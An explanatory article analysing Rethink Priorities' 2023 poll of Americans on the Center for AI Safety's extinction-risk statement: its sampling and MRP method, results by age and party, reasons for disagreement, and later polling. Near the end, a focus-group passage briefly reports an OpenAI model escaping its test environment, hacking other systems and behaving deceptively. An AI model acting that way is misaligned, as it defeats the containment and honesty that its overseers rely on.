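# Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll on the Center for AI Safety's extinction-risk statement

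## The statement, the pollster and how the survey was done

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, asked American adults what they thought of a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had published the statement a few days earlier, signed by prominent AI researchers and company heads. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who developed the survey, published the results on 22 June in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. From 2,407 online responses, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. A statistical model produced these estimates from a sample of paid volunteers, so their accuracy depends a good deal on how the survey and the model worked.

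### The CAIS statement

The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." CAIS explains in a short preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. CAIS also wanted experts who shared the concern to know how many others did.

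The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced the statement on 30 May 2023. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It also claimed public backing, citing a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That poll predated the statement, but the June poll asked respondents about the statement itself.

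Anyone who agrees with the statement accepts three claims: AI poses some risk of extinction, reducing that risk should be a global priority, and the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction. The third claim is loosely worded. In Rethink Priorities' later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss pointed out that readers could take "alongside" to mean equally important, roughly in the same class, or merely part of a wider portfolio of risks. A respondent who accepts the risk but rejects the comparison with nuclear war can still give only one answer. The statement also proposes no policy, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a law, a treaty or a budget.

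### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities funded and conducted the June poll itself, with no outside client. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), its report on an earlier AI survey run on 14 April 2023 (the April poll), describes Rethink Priorities as an independent, non-partisan nonprofit that takes no money from candidates or party committees and does not poll for them. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) lists animal welfare, global health, climate change and AI among its fields of work. Several of these are central causes of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Rethink Priorities posted the June report on the movement's discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum.

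Many people in effective altruism take extinction risk from AI seriously, which gives readers some reason for caution. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of US surveys on AI, rates the June poll as high-quality. But it also notes in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and that its decision to release a survey may depend on the results. Rethink Priorities disclosed that the June survey contained three further questions on AI, whose answers it was keeping for private analysis. But it also published findings that give little support to the view that the public is alarmed. In the April poll, only an estimated 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, and in June most people reported worrying about AI a little or not at all. Selective release remains possible, but the published results do not appear to have been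 chosen for being alarming.

### Recruitment and questions

Respondents came from Prolific, an online platform whose members take surveys and other studies for pay. The June poll therefore used an opt-in sample, made up of people who chose to join the panel, rather than a probability sample, which is drawn at random from the population. On 2 and 3 June, Prolific members registered as adults living in the United States could enter a survey titled "A survey about current attitudes". The title did not mention AI, so people with a special interest in the subject had no reason to enter in greater numbers. The survey took about four minutes and paid £0.60, or roughly $0.76. Rethink Priorities set no quotas for characteristics such as age, race or party, and matched the sample to the population only in the analysis.

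Of the 2,503 people who entered the survey, 2,407 gave consent, answered the questions and passed two attention checks, one at the beginning and one towards the end, among ordinary demographic questions. Excluding the other 96 cannot have changed the results much. If all of them had disagreed with the statement, including them would have lowered a raw agreement figure of 59% to about 57%.

Later research is fairly favorable to this part of the design. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared 13,053 respondents from nine sources of volunteers, including Prolific. According to published reading notes on that study, two trivial attention checks at the start of a survey substantially improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative. A newer danger is AI agents taking surveys in place of people. In *Estimating the threat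 of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found that 6% of Prolific respondents failed at least one of their five best detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific's rate was the lowest among seven platforms. These figures describe Prolific in 2026 and don't measure its membership in June 2023.

Every respondent answered two questions about the CAIS statement, one asking how far they agreed or disagreed with it and the other how far they supported or opposed it. Rethink Priorities counterbalanced the order of the questions and randomized whether the answer scale ran from positive to negative or the reverse. These precautions prevent a habit of picking the first option from pushing the totals in one direction. They don't correct for a tendency to say yes to whatever a survey proposes, because both questions invite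 approval of the same statement. The two questions produced almost equal majorities (59% and 58%), but the same people answered both, and those who agreed with the statement would naturally tend to support it too.

Respondents might also have been swayed by the names behind the statement, if they knew them. Rethink Priorities writes that it presented people with the statement, and its account of the procedure doesn't mention any description of the signers. The exact question wording appears in the report's charts. Elsey and Moss had considered this problem in their April poll, which adapted a YouGov question about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI development. One YouGov version told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They estimated 51% support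 for a pause, compared with YouGov's 58% to 61%, and suggested that their more neutral framing might explain the gap. It may, but one YouGov version also included an opposing view and still found 60% support.

### From 2,407 answers to a national estimate

Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate the adult population's views from its volunteers' answers. The method models answers by demographic group and then weights the groups by their share of the population.

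It starts with a regression, a statistical model of how the chance of each answer varies with a respondent's characteristics. The model in the June poll included age bracket, sex, race, completed education, household income bracket, party identification, region, state and the state's Republican vote share in the 2020 presidential election. It also let the effect of sex differ by race and that of education differ by age.

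The word "multilevel" refers to how the model handles small groups. Suppose age, education, income and race had only four categories each. Combined with two sexes, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, they would make 26,112 combinations, more than ten for every respondent, before party was included. Most combinations would have no respondents. A multilevel model therefore uses information from other groups to estimate each one. Where a state has only a handful of respondents, its estimate relies on the pattern in other states and on how the state voted.

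Poststratification begins with a table of how many adults in the country fall into each combination. Rethink Priorities took these proportions from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. For party identification it turned to Harvard University's 2020 Cooperative Election Study, and used a second multilevel regression to estimate how each demographic group divides by party. The final step is to predict the answer for every combination and average the predictions, with each one counting in proportion to its population:

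estimate = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here N is the number of adults in a combination and p is the share of them whom the model predicts to agree.

An invented example with two groups shows the effect.

| Invented figures | Share of sample | Share of population | Agreement in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Old | 40% | 70% | 65% |

The raw figure is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 65 = 56%. This is too low because young people, who agree less, make up 60% of the sample but only 30% of the population. Weighting each age group by its share of the population gives 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 65 = 60.5%.

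### What the adjustment cannot repair

The correction works only if the old people in the sample answer as old people in general would. If agreement among all old people is really 55%, the true national figure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 55 = 53.5%. The adjusted 60.5% is then further from the true figure than the raw 56% was, because the weighting has given the unrepresentative group more influence. MRP can balance the characteristics in its table, but it cannot correct for differences between panel members and other people of the same age, sex, race, education, income, state and party.

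Such differences do appear in attitudes to AI. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from a sample recruited by the polling company Ipsos to match the census, both in late 2024. The Prolific members were more educated, more liberal and far more used to AI; 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. They also saw AI as less of a threat. The measured demographic differences did not explain this and, if anything, should have made the Prolific group more worried. This suggests that the June poll is more likely to understate concern about AI than to overstate it. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison dates from a year and a half later, it did not include the CAIS statement, and the Ipsos respondents also came from commercial panels.

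Research suggests that opt-in samples generally produce larger errors than random samples. Pew Research Center (2023), in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, compared three opt-in and three probability-based online surveys with 28 benchmarks and found that the average error of the opt-in surveys was twice as large. Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates*, examined eight German surveys. The opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate on single percentages like the 59%, but the gap was smaller for relationships between variables. Adjustment improved the opt-in surveys only somewhat. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) reports that probability panels produce markedly better data but warns that their very low response rates could also lead to large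 biases.

Rethink Priorities acknowledged that no method can correct every sampling bias. Because an online panel may contain too many heavy internet users, it tested whether this affected the results. The survey had asked how often respondents used the internet. This variable could not go into the MRP model, but Elsey and Moss included it in a second, conventional set of weights, and the results barely changed. The survey still could not reach people who are almost entirely offline, but Pew estimated in 2021 that only about 7% of adults never use the internet. If 59% of everyone else agreed with the statement and none of that 7% did, national agreement would still be about 55%. The check is good evidence against a large error from internet use, but it does not address whether respondents were unusually familiar with AI.

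The report gives a separate 95% range for each result instead of a single margin of error. A conventional margin of error, which would be about two points for 2,407 people, assumes a random sample of the population. In *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) reminded members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, that the association has called such margins misleading for opt-in samples. Its code allows other measures of precision if the pollster explains the model behind them. Rethink Priorities used a model to calculate its ranges, which vary in width by question and group and need not be symmetrical. For example, an estimated 13% of adults see no chance at all of extinction from AI by 2100, with a range of 11.1% to 14.6%. The ranges express uncertainty within the model, and would be too narrow if Prolific's members differ from the rest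 of the population in ways the model does not include.

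## How many agreed, and how answers differed by age and party

Rethink Priorities estimated that most US adults favored the CAIS statement in both versions of the question, one asking whether they agreed or disagreed with it and the other whether they supported or opposed it.

| Estimated share of US adults | Agreement format | Support format |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 59% | 58% |
| Against | 26% | 22% |
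| Neutral | 12% | 18% |
| Remainder | 3% | 2% |

The last row is the remainder after the three published figures, and rounding may account for part of it. The rest are probably people who gave no opinion. In August 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample about the statement for its follow-up study of people who disagreed. That survey offered both "Don't know or no opinion" and "Neither agree nor disagree" as answers, and the June poll probably did too.

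The same people answered both questions, so the differences between the columns come from the wording, not from who took part. Changing "agree" to "support" hardly affected the favorable share, but it lowered the unfavorable share by four points and raised the neutral share by six. Rethink Priorities offers no explanation. Perhaps some people disagreed with the statement because they found it exaggerated, but didn't oppose reducing the risk. They might, for example, think AI is much less dangerous than nuclear war. If so, the 22% measures real opposition better than the 26%. The totals aren't enough to test this, because they don't show which people changed their answers.

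Respondents to both questions could also indicate how strongly they agreed. The follow-up study had three favorable answers, from "Somewhat agree" to "Strongly agree", and the June total of 59% likewise combines mild and strong agreement. Someone who found the statement vaguely reasonable therefore counts as much towards that total as someone who considers the matter urgent.

### Age

Disagreement and opposition were highest among people aged 18 to 24, although Rethink Priorities estimated majority support in every age group. That youngest group makes up only about an eighth of US adults, so it had little effect on the national result. Even if only half of them agreed, about 60% agreement among older adults would be enough to produce the overall 59%.

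Young people's greater disagreement with the statement is surprising. In the April poll, Elsey and Moss found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to see some chance of AI causing human extinction, and much more likely to expect AI to become more intelligent than people. Yet the oldest group gave the most support to a pause in AI research.

Moss remarked in the follow-up study that one might have expected young people to be more supportive of reducing AI risk. Rethink Priorities reported that, among the people who disagreed in that study, younger people were especially likely to put other problems first. The April and June polls were separate surveys with different questions, so they can't show that the same young people held both views. But they make it unlikely that young people disagreed more often just because they thought extinction was less likely.

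### Party in the June and April polls

The June poll's model included party identification, but neither the report's text nor Rethink Priorities' September 2023 press release summarizing its AI polls mentions a party difference in answers to the statement. It is unclear whether Democrats and Republicans differed, since pollsters include party in such models whether or not the parties disagree.

Very different party results can produce the same national total, so the total can't be used to work out how agreement differed by party. For example, if Democrats, Independents and Republicans each made up a third of adults, the total would be 59% whether their agreement was 69%, 59% and 49% respectively or 59% in all three groups.

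The April poll provides some evidence by party on related questions. Elsey and Moss designed it to check whether different wording would change the results of earlier polls by YouGov, Monmouth University and Harris-MITRE. They used the same methods as in June. Of 2,523 people sampled, 2,444 gave usable answers to the survey, which took about five minutes and paid £0.75. The version of the report that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum dates the survey to 21 April in two places and to 14 April in its summary.

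Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They found no difference in support by party, but men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group they examined.

Party did matter on regulation. Asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, an estimated 70% of adults said yes, 21% said no, and 9% didn't know. Democrats were more favorable than Republicans or Independents. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have imagined the pause as something AI companies would impose on themselves, without the government, and that the FDA model in particular may have put some people off. Both explanations are plausible, but the poll did not test either.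 The 70% estimate needs some caution because Monmouth asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found only 55% in favor and 41% opposed.

Respondents were also asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list that included nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid impact, a pandemic and AI. An estimated 6% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 3% of Democrats.

These figures don't show that Republicans considered AI more dangerous, because each person could pick only one cause. Far more Democrats chose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else. Elsey and Moss thought that some Republicans who passed over climate change had chosen AI instead. If, to use invented figures, 40% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans chose climate change, then the published 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans who chose AI would be 5% and about 7% of those who didn't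 choose climate change. By that measure, the Republican share would be only a third higher than the Democratic share, instead of twice as high.

When Elsey and Moss asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, Democrats and Republicans were both more optimistic than Independents, largely because Independents more often chose the neutral answer. Party patterns varied so much between questions that the April poll is a poor basis for guessing how each party answered the CAIS statement in June.

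### Party and age in Pulse

Rethink Priorities later published party results for a statement closer in subject to the CAIS one. They come from the second wave of Pulse, its repeated survey of US adults, which began in 2024 and covers attitudes to AI among other subjects. About 5,600 people responded between February and April 2025. Elsey and Moss's *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025) reported the findings on AI that September.

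About half of the respondents (2,818 people) rated several statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. Democrats agreed with it most and Republicans least, with Independents in between. Women agreed more than men, and older adults more than younger ones, especially people aged 65 and over. A statement in favor of accelerating AI development averaged −0.3, and Independents disliked it about as much as Democrats did.

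The age pattern resembles the one in the June poll, and age differences ran in the same direction in the first wave of Pulse, which surveyed 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024. But the danger statement differs from the June question. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) summarizes it as saying that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, and that this calls for research, regulation or pauses in development. Danger to humanity is broader than extinction, and the summary doesn't compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, so a person who thinks the CAIS statement is exaggerated might accept this one.

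Unlike the CAIS statement, the danger statement also refers to policy. Democrats were already more favorable to regulation in April 2023, so some of their greater agreement in 2025 may come from support for the policy rather than a stronger belief in the danger.

The scale also makes a direct comparison harder, because the same average can result from different percentages of people agreeing. The average would be 1.2 if 70% chose +3 and 30% chose −3, but also if 80% chose +1 and 20% chose +2, in which case everyone would have agreed. Pulse is good evidence that Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans by early 2025, but nobody can infer from it how the parties split on the CAIS statement nearly two years earlier.

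### Worry since 2023

Pulse also included a question from the April and June polls on how much people worry in their daily lives about the effects of AI on themselves and society. The wording was similar enough for Rethink Priorities to compare the four surveys.

| Level of worry about AI | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
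| Not at all or only a little bit | 72% | 68% | 60% | 56% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |

Worry grew, although most people still worried a little at most. To compare all the answers at once, Rethink Priorities used a measure called the probability of superiority. It is the chance that a person picked at random from the later survey reports more worry than a person picked at random from the earlier one, with ties counted as half:

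probability of superiority = P(later person worries more) + ½ × P(both worry equally)

The measure compares worry in random pairs of people and splits the ties, so a value of 50% means no overall difference. Rethink Priorities put the second wave of Pulse at 59% against April 2023 and 57% against June 2023, which it calls modest but reliable increases. The value was only 51% against the first wave, with a range of 50% to 52%. The report incorrectly describes the first two values as the share of adults who would report more worry in 2025 than in 2023, but the measure can't show how many individuals became more worried.

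Worry also differed by party in 2025, with Democrats the most worried, Republicans the least, and Independents in between. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss had found relatively little variation between demographic groups and mentioned only slight differences by education and income. A party gap may have opened since then, but Rethink Priorities did not test whether the gap had changed.

Rethink Priorities expected a third wave later in 2025 to show whether worry was leveling off, but it does not appear to have published any results from that wave by December 2026. In a comment on Elsey and Moss's 2024 report, Moss explained that changes in funding had already reduced a planned monthly survey to a quarterly one.

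According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 52% of adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share had jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely moved. This is consistent with the rise in Pulse, because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become much more worried without changing their answer.

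Age differences may have changed more than overall agreement. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports rising concern and falling excitement among young adults in the same June 2026 survey. The youngest adults were the most likely to reject the CAIS statement in 2023. They may be less likely to reject it now, though Pew's question did not mention extinction.

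## What agreeing and disagreeing meant

The CAIS statement covers only whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. People can agree with it without thinking extinction likely or worrying about it often, and even those who worry a great deal may dislike every proposed policy. The June poll asked about likelihood and worry separately, and respondents were less alarmed than 59% agreement might suggest. Rethink Priorities published no policy question from that survey, so the evidence on policy comes from other sources.

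### Likelihood and worry

Rethink Priorities asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that US adults' answers would average 26%, with a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

A minority of very high answers explains the gap between these figures. For example, if ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80, the mean would be 26.3 and the most common answer would be 1. The median would be 15, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. If the three highest answers had all been 30 instead, the mean would fall to 15.3 and the median would stay at 15.

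For this reason, Rethink Priorities warns that the 26% may mislead and advises anyone reporting such figures to show how the answers are spread. Experts' answers are skewed too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

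Rethink Priorities also cautions that people who give a probability may not understand what it implies, and that answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The rare events among the examples may have pulled these answers down, but percentages may push answers up, because people seldom think in fractions of a percent.

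The June figures also fit poorly with answers to other questions. In the April poll, which offered verbal answers, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% in each of two small samples of Americans asked about extinction from any cause within 100 years. If people held settled views on the subject, their estimate for AI alone could hardly be three times their estimate for all causes together.

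The public reaction to experts' numbers in 2026 is another reason for doubt. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Yet half of US adults would already have given 15% or more in June 2023. Perhaps hearing such a number from the people building the technology is more frightening than producing one for a survey. Many respondents in 2023 may also never have thought about the question before and just picked a number.

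Worry was low by comparison, with 68% of adults worrying "only a little bit" or less. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs and misinformation, so daily worry about extinction was presumably even lower.

The same people answered both questions, so many of those who agreed with the statement must not have been very worried. If 59% of adults agreed and 68% worried little or not at all, at least 27% (59 + 68 − 100) were in both groups. That is nearly half of those who agreed, and the real overlap could be much larger.

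These views are consistent. Few people worry daily about nuclear war, yet many want governments to prevent it. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can also have good reason to make preventing it a priority. In expected value reasoning, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be, a 1% chance of eight billion deaths counts the same as 80 million certain deaths.

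But Coleman and colleagues found little sign that people set their priorities this way. In one experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but made no detectable difference to how participants ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, a short lesson in expected value reasoning left priorities unchanged, and participants who took it gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction. People's estimates of that chance therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much priority they give extinction.

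### Why people disagreed

The June poll did not show why an estimated 26% of adults disagreed with the statement. For the follow-up study, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new respondents from Prolific, asked whether they agreed, and had them briefly explain their answer. Of these, 342 disagreed. Lance Bush coded their explanations by theme, and Moss checked the coding. One explanation could count towards several themes.

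| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is not a threat at present |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can restrain it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or autonomy to do harm |
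| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |

Much of the disagreement was about the comparison in the statement. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others named problems the statement leaves out, especially climate change. People who said AI was not yet a threat often judged it by the products they knew. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages."

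Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's present weakness as enough reason not to act now. They may have assumed that AI would stay weak for a long time, or that there would be time to respond later, but few said so.

Of those who disagreed, 7.9% raised both the objection about importance and the one about timing, and 49.7% (36 + 21.6 − 7.9) raised at least one. About half therefore gave a reason compatible with believing that AI could one day be very dangerous.

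Rethink Priorities divided the group at its median age of 30 and found the "other priorities" theme in 43.3% of younger people's explanations and 27.8% of older people's. If the two age groups did not really differ, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.27% of the time, so the result would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 18 comparisons. But the analysis was exploratory, and Rethink Priorities had not predicted this difference and recommends checking it in a larger sample. Older people more often denied that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), but that difference was barely significant and would not remain so after correction for even two comparisons.

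The percentages describe 342 people on Prolific. Rethink Priorities did not weight the percentages to the population, so they do not estimate how common each objection is among Americans. People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Someone who dislikes the statement's gloomy tone may cite climate change as the reason, but would still disagree without the comparison. Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of those who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky, so there is no similar breakdown of their reasons.

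### From agreement to policy

It is tempting to conclude from 59% agreement that the American public wants strong action on AI. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most US adults agree with the CAIS statement.
2. People who agree with it consider extinction from AI a high priority compared with other problems.
3. People who consider it a high priority want the government to take strong action.
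4. They would support the particular action that someone is proposing.

The poll supports the first premise, within the limits of its sample, but leaves little margin. It found that 59% agreed with the statement. If more than nine of those percentage points come from people who don't want strong action, then the people who both agree and want strong action are not a majority.

Whether agreement reflects a high priority is much less certain, because the June poll didn't ask people to weigh AI against anything else. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when a separate sample of 251 ranked eight issues, they put extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and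 car crashes.

Even within the first sample, many answers conflicted. While 62.7% called preventing extinction the top priority, 71.4% said extinction would have to be more likely than they believed it was to deserve that status. At least 34.1% (62.7 + 71.4 − 100) must therefore have given both answers. These questions concerned extinction in general, and they set a higher bar than the CAIS statement, which calls reducing the risk from AI only "a global priority". Someone who ranks AI sixth can honestly agree with that, so agreement is weak evidence of how highly people rank the problem.

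The evidence on whether such people want strong government action is more favorable. Coleman and colleagues found that 92.4% of the first sample thought humanity could do something to reduce extinction risks. Participants in the second sample rated governments as better able to do this than companies, charities or social movements. The median participant in the first sample also wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on the problem, compared with the 2% they thought it was spending, but participants didn't have to give up any income to say so. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies for making AI as high a priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

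Support also depends on the policy. In the April poll, far more people backed a federal agency for AI than a pause in some research. More recently, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Supporters of a ban and supporters of mandatory safety tests could both cite the 59%, but the June poll cannot show that either policy has majority support.

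By 2026, polls with direct questions about action had provided better evidence for the conclusion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of those surveyed supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which about eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. These results make it likely that most Americans now want some form of restraint. But they were collected more than three years after the June 2023 poll, so they can't show what people had in mind when they agreed with the CAIS statement.

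Disagreement with the statement is even weaker evidence that someone opposes action on AI. One respondent in the follow-up study rejected the idea of extinction but thought AI "should be carefully used and monitored". Another somewhat disagreed because they thought regulation would keep AI safe. Rethink Priorities suggested that people who objected to the comparison with nuclear war might still support reducing the risk, but it did not ask them.

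Later findings support that suggestion. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported safety standards. At least 13% must therefore have supported standards without expressing that concern, which is about half of the 27% who were unconcerned or gave no opinion. People may want standards because of more ordinary dangers. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

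Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers similar evidence from focus groups that reacted to scripts about AI risk. Participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of more regulation. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but they show that people can support a policy without accepting the most extreme reason for it.

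Some of those who disagreed in 2023 probably opposed action. A few respondents in the follow-up study disliked pessimism about AI and wanted society to embrace the technology. The study can't show how many would have voted against a particular law.

### Whether talk of extinction persuades people

Rethink Priorities wondered in 2023 whether the word "extinction", or the comparison with nuclear war, might put people off, and suggested testing different messages. Several tests since then suggest that messages about extinction can change what people believe about AI, but are less effective than other messages at making people want to act.

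Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, surveying 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three rounds for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the extinction headlines reduced concern about those harms, an effect some critics of the CAIS statement had feared.

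Longer texts had a mixed effect in a smaller experiment. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but they also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence in safety testing. The safety-testing result is less secure because the questions before and after the reading were different, while the question about society stayed the same. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, which is closer to the concern behind the CAIS statement.

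Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience about the CAIS statement itself at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and then discussed objections with Kestin. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, since almost everyone already agreed, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

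People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the changes lasted. The result is evidence that a long argument can change interested people's estimates, at least in the short term.

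Agreeing with a statement is different from being willing to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans to find out which would best motivate them to take an action such as signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, while existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

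This method measures only relative appeal. One theme has to rank last even if every message persuades people, so the result doesn't show that talk of extinction has no effect or drives people away. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. Still, the low ranking fits the follow-up study, in which many people found other problems more pressing.

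The source of a warning may also matter. In its first focus groups, in July 2026, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, much as CAIS had relied on prominent signers. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced them with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. A real incident directly counters the objection that AI is not yet dangerous, which more than a fifth of the people who disagreed had raised in 2023. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an open acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

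## How the figures were reported, cited and matched by other polls

Rethink Priorities posted its report on the June poll to the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 June 2023, and its follow-up study on 15 August. On 28 September it issued a press release summarizing both, along with the April poll. By then, two other polls of Americans had included the CAIS statement.

### The press release and its error

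In the release, Rethink Priorities correctly reported the number of respondents and the results for both versions of the question. It also included the finding that most people worried little about AI. But it described the sample only as "post-stratified to be representative of the U.S. population", without mentioning that respondents had opted in to a survey panel, and it left out the June report's caution that people who agree with the statement may not support particular policies.

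The missing caution matters because the headline reported majority support for regulating AI and added "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority", which presents the belief as the reason for the support. The two results came from separate surveys. In April, 70% favored a federal regulator, and in June, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement. Even if neither view changed in between, the figures show only that at least 29% of adults (70 + 59 − 100) held both. The headline also leaves out the word "extinction", so a reader could take "AI risk" to mean lost jobs or misinformation.

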